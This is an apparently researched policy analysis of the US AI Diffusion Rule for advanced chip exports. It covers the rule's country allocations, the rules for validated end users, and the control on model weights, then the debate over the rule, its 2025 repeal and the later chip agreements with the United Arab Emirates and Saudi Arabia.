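A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license. The limit applied to the combined purchases of the buyer's ultimate parent company and all its subsidiaries, from all sellers. The chips had to come directly from an exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, put the overwhelming majority of chip orders within the annual limit.

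This exception depended heavily on buyers telling the truth. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warns that a buyer that had reached its limit could order through a company that had not, and that exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes its chips on.

Larger orders needed a license and counted against the country's allocation, which totaled 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until it had licensed that amount and would then refuse further applications. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and a chip that broke or left the country freed up its share of the allocation.

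Every country in the middle group got the same allocation, regardless of its population or data center plans, so India could import no more chips under its allocation than Iceland could. If all 120 countries had used their full allocations, they would have held about 6 million H100-equivalents in total, or about a third of the world stock of 17.1 million that Stanford HAI later reported. The limit was therefore mainly a way to stop any one country from building up a lot of compute outside approved data centers, rather than a cap on the group's total.

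A government could double its country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House said these agreements would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when the rule was published.

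BIS planned to track each country's remaining allocation on a public web page, but the rule did not say how it would choose between applicants if they requested more than was left. CSIS expected companies to apply before their purchase orders were final to secure a share, which would have made the published balance unreliable.

### National validated end users

A company that wanted more chips than its country's allocation allowed could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to become a national validated end user. It would then have its own allocation in each country where BIS approved it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips under this allocation would not count against the country's. Several companies could hold this status in one country.

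The company's allocation grew from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.58 billion by the end of that year, 4.27 billion by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS evidently started from numbers of chips, because at 15,825 TPP per H100 these amounts equal round numbers of H100s (40,000, 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000). It set the amounts to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

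In return, the company accepted far more supervision than other buyers. Its data centers had to meet the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, have no windows in the server areas, and have either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, vet its staff for ties to the Chinese government and military, and count its chips for BIS twice a year. It had to give BIS a customer list and show that it could prove the chips were still in the approved country, for example by timing signals to and from nearby secure servers.

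Approval could also depend on the applicant's government. One part of the rule made a company eligible only if its government had an arrangement with Washington, while another provided only that Washington might seek assurances before approving an application. Under the first provision, a company could meet every security requirement and still be ineligible because its government had no such arrangement.

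This turned the approach to G42 into a standard offer, a form of leverage in the terms Carnegie later used. A company could get up to six times as many chips as its whole country's basic allocation if it cut its technical dependence on China and let American officials check that it had.

### One company, three orders

If a Polish company wanted to buy H100s for a data center near Warsaw, the rule's requirements would depend on how many it ordered.

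An order for 1,000 chips comes to 15.8 million TPP, within the annual limit for small orders. The company signs its certificate, the seller notifies BIS, and the chips can be exported without a license. The order doesn't count against Poland's allocation, and the company can buy nearly 700 more chips on the same terms that year.

An order for 10,000 chips bound for Poland comes to 158 million units of total processing performance (TPP), almost six times the limit for small orders, so the seller needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes approval if Poland has enough of its allocation left. The order uses just over a fifth of the full allocation, so it will fail if four others of the same size come first, however harmless its purpose.

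An order for 100,000 chips comes to about 1.58 billion TPP, slightly more than twice Poland's entire allocation, so BIS would refuse it. The order would still be too large if the Polish government reached an agreement to double the allocation. The company would have to become a national validated end user and take delivery in stages. The schedule allows it 40,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 and another 20,000 in each following quarter, so it would reach 100,000 in the last quarter of the year.

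A German company could have placed the same order without a license, with the certificate as its main paperwork.

The Polish company could also rent chips from an American cloud company. This would have been the easiest option for most purposes, and Carnegie explains that officials wanted American cloud companies to control access to chips in the middle group. However, a cloud company with validated status needed permission from BIS to rent the Polish company chips for training one of the most advanced models.

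### Universal validated end users and the location limits

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for a broader status called universal validated end user. A single approval covered data centers everywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The company had to meet similar security requirements and give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. Its chips did not count against any country's allocation.

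BIS limited these companies by share, not by a fixed amount:

- at least 75 percent of the company's AI compute had to be in the United States and the partner countries together, which left at most 25 percent for the middle group;
- at most 7 percent could be in any one country in the middle group;
- an American company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States.

The last limit did not apply to a British or Japanese cloud company. An American company that built only in the United States and partner countries did not need universal status or have to keep to these shares.

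Take an American cloud company with one million H100s. At least 500,000 must be in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it needs at least four such countries to use the full quarter. One arrangement that reaches all the limits would be:

| Location | H100s | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50% |
| Partner countries | 250,000 | 25% |
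| Malaysia | 70,000 | 7% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% |
| Brazil | 70,000 | 7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 40,000 | 4% |

The 70,000 chips in Malaysia are more than Malaysia's basic allocation, and a second American company of the same size could add another 70,000. So the rule limited what Malaysian companies could own much more tightly than what Malaysian territory could host. The same difference between owning and hosting compute appears in Epoch AI's figures.

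The limits also made foreign expansion depend on expansion at home. Suppose the company wants 10,000 more chips in Malaysia, which would bring its total there to 80,000. That can be no more than 7 percent of its chips worldwide, so it must have at least 80,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 1.143 million. The company has to add about 133,000 chips elsewhere before it can use the extra 10,000, and at least 71,000 of the 133,000 have to be in the United States to keep half of its compute there.

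Percentage limits favored companies that were already large. Under universal status, a cloud company with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 in any one country in the middle group, a tenth of what its larger competitor could put there. BIS measured the shares in total processing performance, so a company could fit more chips under the 7 percent limit by sending its older ones abroad. The larger competitor could have placed about 220,000 A100s in Malaysia instead of 70,000 H100s.

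### What happens to a fixed cap when chips improve

BIS set its limits in compute because individual chips differ so much in power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. A limit on the number of chips would have grown looser with every new generation. A limit in TPP works the other way, because the number of chips it allows is:

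number of chips = cap in TPP ÷ TPP of one chip

TPP must be based on a chip's speed in ordinary, dense calculations. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that the measure ignores the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros.

CSIS converted the limits into newer Nvidia chips. The 50,000 H100s in a country allocation become about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, which implies roughly 60,000 TPP for a GB300. At that rate, the main limits were:

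| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation with an agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 71,200 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 |

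CSIS then assumed that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, a rate it took from Epoch AI. At that rate, performance rises by a factor of 2^(2/1.9), or about 2.1, in two years, so the country allocation shrinks to about 6,400 typical 2027 chips.

The falling number of chips, which CSIS treats as a loss of compute, overstates the harm. By the rule's measure, 13,200 GB300s do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, so a country with that allocation can still do whatever it could do before. But it falls behind others, because companies without a fixed cap can keep adding compute.

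BIS's schedule gives a rough measure of that loss. It based the national validated end users' allocations on how fast it expected the largest clusters to grow, and those allocations rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. A country's allocation is 25 percent larger than a single validated company's at the start, but less than a sixth as large by 2027. A government that did not want its companies to accept American supervision would have lost little by waiting at first, but more with each quarter that passed.

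The small-order limit also covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful, because it renewed every January but did not increase. A university would not have needed a license to buy 500 H100s but would have needed one to buy 500 GB300s.

### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the export of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are models whose developers do not publish their weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that this was the first time the United States had put such weights under export control.

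The rule required a license to send such weights to any country if training the model had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would deny licenses by default for companies headquartered outside the partner group. It argued that a single theft could be irreversible because a thief can copy weights endlessly. Companies from the United States and the partner countries could still store weights in most of the world without a license if the facility met the rule's security standards.

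No model then on the market reached the threshold, according to Carnegie. The rule also exempted open models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because nobody would gain much by stealing it. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open model.

The chip caps alone would not have stopped countries in the middle group from training models of this size. At 40 percent of their full 16-bit speed, 50,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, while the 1,700 chips in a small order would take nearly five years. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold, though by then the leading developers would probably have moved on to larger ones.

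BIS covered this case in two other ways. Validated end users could not train such a model in a middle-group country without permission. A new foreign direct product rule also applied to weights produced abroad with controlled chips, so a Polish company that trained such a model in Warsaw on H100s would have needed an American license to send it to another country, unless an exemption applied. Washington therefore had some control over a model based on where the chips were, who owned the company, or where the hardware came from.

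*Sovereign by necessity?* explains that the repeal left in place the legal authority behind this control, which comes from a 2018 law. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in the magazine Lawfare that on June 12, 2026, BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. That order went further than the 2025 rule because it applied to people who only used the models and made no exception for the 18 partners.

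## The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule

Companies, foreign governments and policy researchers argued over the AI Diffusion Rule for the four months before the Trump administration dropped it. Companies never had to follow the rule, so its effects could not be observed. But both sides made predictions about smuggling, Chinese competition and the location of data centers, and several can be checked against figures from 2025 and 2026.

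### The case for a worldwide rule

Defenders of the rule argued that controls on selected countries only move smuggling elsewhere. According to the Carnegie Endowment, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia. Carnegie expected controls on Southeast Asia to push it to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. A worldwide license requirement would leave smugglers fewer places to go.

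Checks by the sellers had not solved the problem. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, cited reports that Nvidia inspected data centers once to confirm that its chips were there, and that the operators then shipped everything out. Goodrich compared the Bureau of Industry and Security's task to finding a needle in a haystack, because the agency had few enforcement staff and no record of where the chips were. The rule would have created such a record for the largest buyers.

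Smuggling turned out to be a bigger problem than early estimates suggested. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers could bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, according to the law firm Steptoe. Epoch AI's later median estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which would take more than 50 years at that rate.

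It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the smugglers. Each company in the middle group could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so 59 shell companies could have brought in 100,000. Carnegie thought this limit was higher than research and small businesses typically needed.

Defenders also wanted to keep the largest training clusters out of countries that had cheap power but whose interests differed from those of the United States. Goodrich compared the clusters to chip factories, which Asian governments had attracted with billions of dollars in incentives while the American share of chip manufacturing fell from nearly 40 percent in 1990 to less than 20 percent. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had more than a trillion dollars to attract data centers in the same way. Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as an attempt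 to prevent new dependencies on nondemocratic states.

This shift has not yet happened on the scale that defenders feared. Even without the rule, the American share of newly acquired compute has been rising. But large data centers take years to build, and several of the biggest Gulf projects were planned for after 2027.

Finally, defenders said that most buyers would hardly notice the rule. Yair Geva, an Israeli technology lawyer, said in Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* that most orders from universities, research institutes, health organizations and technology companies were below the 1,700-chip limit. Israel's planned supercomputer for universities and industry, for example, needed 1,000 graphics processors. Goodrich pointed out that even a new American supercomputer for modeling nuclear weapons, with 44,000 processors, would fit within a single country's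 basic allocation.

### Partners in the middle group

Many partner governments objected more to their place in the middle group than to the number of chips they could buy. *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (Polish Press Agency, 2025) reports that Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible" and complained that Washington had not informed Poland in advance. He also said the American administration did not understand that Poland was a loyal ally.

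Yet a deputy minister said in a radio interview that Poland was using less than 10 percent of its new limit (Notes from Poland, 2025). The minister expected a problem only in the long term. After the Trump administration dropped the rule, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski called the dispute "a storm in a teacup" in remarks carried by PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. He said the quota had been five times what Poland needed, "but we were annoyed there were some categories and groups."

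The categories also divided the European Union, with 10 members in the favored group and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes the split as a blow to EU unity. The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk."

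Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, wondered whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow the country's development. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*, the science group CH++ calculated that Switzerland could import about 16,500 of the latest chips through 2027, and that its 20 largest companies could easily use 60 percent of them. A new machine as powerful as the country's Alps supercomputer, which has 10,752 older Nvidia chips, would use only about a fifth of the allocation. Alps itself would not count because it was built before 2025.

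Uncertainty was a more immediate problem for the Swiss. Marcel Salathé of the technical university EPFL said researchers were planning their chip needs for the next five years and couldn't do that without being sure they would receive their orders. Switzerland later hired the Washington lobbying firm Akin Gump, Swissinfo reported.

The best reply to these complaints is that chips can also be diverted through friendly countries, so the favored countries needed reliable export controls too. Israel's economy ministry partly accepted this by promising legislation to meet American standards. An earlier process to protect shared technology had stalled when the Israeli government fell (Globes, *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*, 2025). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other governments' unilateral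 controls, but would act against companies that used deception to evade them (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025).

But a minister said in *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, that the United States had not specified what countries must do to move to another tier. Singapore planned to work within the rule by helping American cloud companies and local firms obtain validated status. Balakrishnan said Singapore was "in good company" in the middle group.

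India had a stronger complaint about the number of chips it could import. An American semiconductor executive quoted in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) article expected India's growing demand to exceed its allocation soon, and warned that the 7 percent limit could also restrict American cloud companies' investments. CSIS put India's planned data center capacity at about 3 gigawatts, excluding a proposed campus in Gujarat that could add about 3 more.

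A longer list of favored countries would probably have satisfied Poland and Switzerland at little risk, since they were not close to their limits. India needed either a much larger allocation or a place on the list. CSIS also warned that forbidding a country to try to lead in AI is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

### Would buyers turn to China?

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, suggested renaming the rule after Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and SMIC, the Chinese companies it expected to benefit. Chinese companies could fill the gap left by American suppliers only if China had chips to spare and foreign buyers could use them.

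In January 2025, Chinese suppliers were struggling to fill orders at home, and Goodrich said nobody had found a data center outside China with Chinese chips equal to even 10,000 H100s. Buyers would also have had to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Of about 260 AI systems with known hardware, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, had found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. For buyers who wanted to avoid the license process, Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the rule did not restrict, was an easier option than Chinese chips.

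Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production varied widely. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire recounts the Commerce Department's June 2025 forecast that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans put its output at 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire tested a deliberately high figure of 800,000. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced that many, which suggests the Commerce Department's forecast was far too low.

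McGuire calculated that even 800,000 Huawei chips would have supplied only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's 2025 production. Huawei also depended heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expected Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in compute is much larger, with Huawei producing 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. Even at the extremes of these estimates, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that all Chinese vendors together will ship about 2.12 million high-end chips, and that Huawei will supply more than half of the domestic market.

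Chinese buyers still want more chips than Huawei can make. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei plans to make 750,000 units of its 950PR in 2026, probably too few to meet demand. Huawei has also raised the price of its 950DT by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, about half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

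There is little sign of large exports. In September 2026, Huawei was still exploring foreign markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. McGuire found no evidence in late 2025 that a Chinese company owned and operated any large AI data center outside China.

The critics were therefore wrong that China could quickly replace American suppliers worldwide, though it could still supply a few chosen projects. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the rule's basic three-year allocation for a single country. Goodrich warned that China might use American H20s at home and export some of its own chips to prominent projects to make the rule look like a failure.

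The objection is harder to dismiss over a longer period. Heim thought the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's chip shortage would last. CSIS expected some countries to seek a "third way" by developing their own less powerful chips, which could meet many commercial needs without matching Nvidia's best. India's technology minister spoke of producing an Indian graphics processor by 2029. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) interprets this as a possible response to American control. But designing a chip at home would not by itself make India independent, because the foreign direct product rule would still give Washington influence over advanced chips made with American equipment.

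### Washington's control over computing

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) objected on economic grounds that the rule would create a "centrally planned global computing economy." Officials would approve a small group of cloud companies, which would decide which middle-group countries received scarce chips. Those companies would grow close to their regulators and press for rules that protected their position. New companies would struggle to compete, and buyers would pay more.

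Brookings also expected the location limits to leave small countries short of chips, because cloud companies would use most of the share they could place in middle-group countries in a few large markets such as India and Brazil. These chips are also used for scientific and data-processing work unrelated to AI, so a shortage would affect more than AI developers.

Heim replied that officials already controlled some of these sales shipment by shipment, and that universal validated status would replace many licenses with one approval. The limits would also have required little immediate change, because more than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and the favored countries brought the total to more than three-quarters.

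Microsoft, one of the rule's expected beneficiaries, also urged the Trump administration to roll back part of the restrictions on February 27, 2025, according to GZERO Media's *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far?*. Brookings's prediction about lobbying could still be right, since a company can benefit from limits on its competitors while opposing limits on itself. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought companies with universal status would gain enormously.

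Brookings was most persuasive about the 7 percent limit. Even Carnegie, which favored country tiers, wanted to remove it because the 25 percent limit and the security requirements already dealt with most of the risk. The concern about American control would also remain if a country could rent all the compute it needed. Heim compared cloud access to the banking system, in which customers get what they need on demand but the provider can cut them off.

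### Lost sales

Nvidia said the rule threatened "to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide." Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take the company over the 7 percent limit. Brookings said that foreign sales help American companies pay for the next generation of chips, so losing those sales could eventually weaken the U.S. technological lead.

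Nvidia's share price fell 11 percent in the week reports of the restrictions emerged, according to Globes. Investors may have been worried about the restrictions, but other news can also move share prices. Neither Goodrich nor Heim had yet seen an affected company warn its shareholders of losses. Heim suggested that companies might be protesting loudly because a new administration could still cancel the rule.

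The rule's effect on total sales would have depended on whether chips or data center space was scarcer. If customers were waiting for chips, Nvidia could have sold a chip meant for Malaysia to someone else. Patel replied that Western countries had too few data centers to take every redirected chip. CSIS expected Australia, which had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity and no import limit, to attract many of the displaced projects.

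The chip shortage has continued, which suggests that Nvidia would have found other buyers for most of the affected chips. Those sales would not have helped companies such as Oracle that had already chosen sites in the middle group of countries.

Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data center capacity was projected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half designed for advanced Nvidia chips. Steptoe estimated that 320,000 H100s would use at most 0.2 gigawatts. At that rate, Malaysia's basic allocation would have filled less than 2 percent of the capacity designed for such chips. American cloud companies could have filled more of it under their own limits, but probably not all.

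Some of that demand, however, came from Chinese companies. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. The rule's defenders saw blocking sales that gave Chinese companies access to American chips as part of its purpose.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

CSIS had predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. Instead, on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff not to enforce it.

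The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons for rescinding the rule. The rule would have held back American innovation with burdensome requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The companies and the partner governments had raised the same objections. Kessler promised to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, and the bureau said it would issue a replacement rule later.

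The announcement did not offer another way to limit how much compute companies could build in each country. It dealt with China through guidance on preventing diversion and warnings about letting Chinese AI models use American chips. BIS also warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips. Bean's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* explains that the administration considered this a violation of American export law, even outside the United States. So the administration was trying to prevent backfill by discouraging purchases of Chinese chips while making American ones easier to buy.

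Poland's embassy in Washington thanked the administration. Concern about Huawei continued to influence American policy and, according to McGuire, was part of the reason the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China itself.

### Carnegie's four options and what followed

Shortly before the decision, Carnegie compared four possible replacements for the rule: revised country tiers, an American monopoly, repeal alone, and bargaining with each country. It preferred the revised tiers, which would add Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the EU to the favored group and give India a larger allocation. To make shell companies less useful, Carnegie suggested cutting the license-free limit to about 300 H100s a year, then doubling it annually for three years as chips improved.

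Carnegie acknowledged that tiers would still be complicated. Without these changes, it expected partners to remain resentful, India to reach its limit quickly and smugglers to exploit small orders. The administration did not adopt the revised system in 2025, so the changes went untested that year.

An American monopoly would have meant restricting sales even to close allies. Carnegie expected such restrictions to drive away American companies' foreign customers and damage cooperation with allies, including joint research. Washington did not pursue a monopoly, and the American share of new compute has grown without one, which weakens the case for taking those risks.

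The outcome in May 2025 was closest to repeal without a replacement. The older controls on China, the Gulf and Central Asia remained, but most other countries no longer faced a cap. Carnegie predicted that smuggling would continue, further rounds of controls would follow, and the industry would shift toward the Gulf and other places with generous subsidies.

Later events support the prediction about smuggling. *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, refers to an American indictment in March 2026 over the diversion of AI technology to China. In September, The Straits Times reported that smugglers were still getting modest quantities of Nvidia's most advanced chips into China. The license rule of November 2026 covered Southeast Asia and Brazil, much as Carnegie had expected when it named Asia and Latin America as likely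 places for new controls. These events do not prove that the Diffusion Rule would have stopped the smuggling. The predicted move of the industry abroad has not yet appeared in the worldwide compute figures.

Carnegie expected bargaining separately with each country to overwhelm the government, because the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments can each object to a license or add conditions. The result might be bad deals or almost no exports. Bean raised a similar concern after the repeal, noting that the Commerce Department would have to enforce the agreements as well as negotiate them. Steptoe warned that different terms for each country could make diversion easier.

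The administration began bargaining that same month. During President Trump's visit to the Middle East, Saudi and Emirati companies announced large purchases of American chips, including a preliminary Emirati commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia processors a year. McGuire reported in December that the United States planned to sell the Emirates 35,000 Nvidia GB300s in 2025. The slow start is consistent with Carnegie's warning about delays, although the Emirates also needed time to build data centers for the chips.

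## The chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The bargaining that began in the Gulf in May 2025 depended on a license requirement that had been in place for a year and a half. Without it, Saudi and Emirati companies could have ordered Nvidia's best chips as freely as German companies could, and Washington would have had little to trade.

### Why the Gulf states needed licenses

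The October 2023 rule covered the Gulf through Country Group D:4, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The group had nothing to do with AI, but it already included the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Carnegie Endowment says the Biden administration extended the controls to the Middle East partly because it worried that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The Emirates were an obvious possible route because they are a major shipping and trading hub.

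Despite the presumption of approval, Microsoft and OpenAI waited months for licenses to bring chips into the Emirates, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of reports by the Wall Street Journal and Datacenter Dynamics.

### Microsoft and G42

The first agreement was a business deal to which Washington attached conditions. Varma reports in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that Microsoft said in 2024 it would invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42. G42 had to reduce its ties to China to get chips, and Steptoe adds that it agreed to new security measures. ServerNews describes a complete break with China. Both accounts are secondhand, and neither rests on a published agreement.

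The Biden administration also wanted a broader agreement with the Emirati government but never reached one. Carnegie reports that the delays frustrated both Microsoft and the Emiratis.

Doubts about G42 continued after the deal. Cerebras, an American chip designer with close financial ties to G42, had to postpone its stock market listing while it tried to satisfy US regulators. Meanwhile, Huawei tried to sell its AI chips to the Emirates.

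### From announcements to licenses

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates announced a joint 5-gigawatt AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, the main project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips that G42 is developing with American companies. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a state-backed AI company. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain* reports that the two countries' agreements covered hundreds of thousands of chips in total.

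These announcements did not authorize any shipments. The first large approvals came on November 19, 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) put the value at roughly $1 billion.

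By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to all of Saudi Arabia for three years. But the rule would also have let a single company under close American supervision reach that level during 2026, so the November approvals were not much more generous than what the Biden administration had planned to offer.

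The buyers planned to buy many more chips. Humain said on the same day that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as it had permission to buy. The Emirates' preliminary commitment was for 500,000 processors a year. If these were all GB300s, one year's purchases would match the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s, nearly six times the Diffusion Rule's 2027 limit for a supervised company in one country.

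### The Emirates' new status

In January 2026, G42's management still expected its first chips "within months," according to ServerNews. The next month, the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and the Emirates supported the campaign. On July 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security upgraded the Emirates' export status. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the bureau cited the Emirates' support for the campaign, their status as a "Major Defense Partner," and their commitment to preventing diversion.

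BIS moved the Emirates out of group D:4 and into A:5, which contains many of America's closest partners. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, notes that no other Arab country had received this status. The move would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips. Instead, BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates and exempted certain recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
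- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user in the Emirates are on the list, so G42 cannot use it to transfer chips to an unlisted company. *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, explains that BIS based the remaining requirement on the Diffusion Rule, whose text was still in the regulations in July.

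The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 6 or apply to keep their status. It does not explain what would make an Emirati company American. A few days after the announcement, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

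Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense or Energy Departments, which can object to ordinary license applications. BIS also said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

Saudi Arabia did not get a similar upgrade, so Humain still needs licenses and is more exposed to political changes in Washington. Hancock reported in November that Gulf governments were worried about slower approvals, as members of Congress pushed to add several chip-control bills to the annual defense bill.

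### Construction by December 2026

On December 8, 2026, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced construction milestones at two Emirati sites (TradeArabia, *G42 completes major construction milestones at UAE-US AI Campus*, 2026). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna had completed two buildings in Abu Dhabi for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. The two buildings provide a fifth of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE and 4 percent of that planned for the whole campus. The buildings' completion does not show how many chips are running.

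In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Nvidia announced in October that they would install around 27,000 AI chips and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with larger installations from mid-2027. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's company xAI.

Humain's figures imply about 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 would use roughly 110 megawatts, or just over half the capacity of the two buildings in Abu Dhabi. G42 would have needed more licenses to fill the buildings with its own GB300s if BIS had not changed the rule in July.

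### What Washington asked for in return

The US government has published the main quantities and some of the legal conditions, but far less about security.

In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (November 23, 2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company. By contrast, the July rule for the Emirates names eight American companies but does not reserve a share for them or limit how many chips anyone on the list can import.

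BIS says the Emirates also reaffirmed a commitment from the May 2025 framework to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, but its announcement gives no amount or deadline. ServerNews reports a much broader Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. That total covers many other industries, so it does not measure what the Emirates offered for chips.

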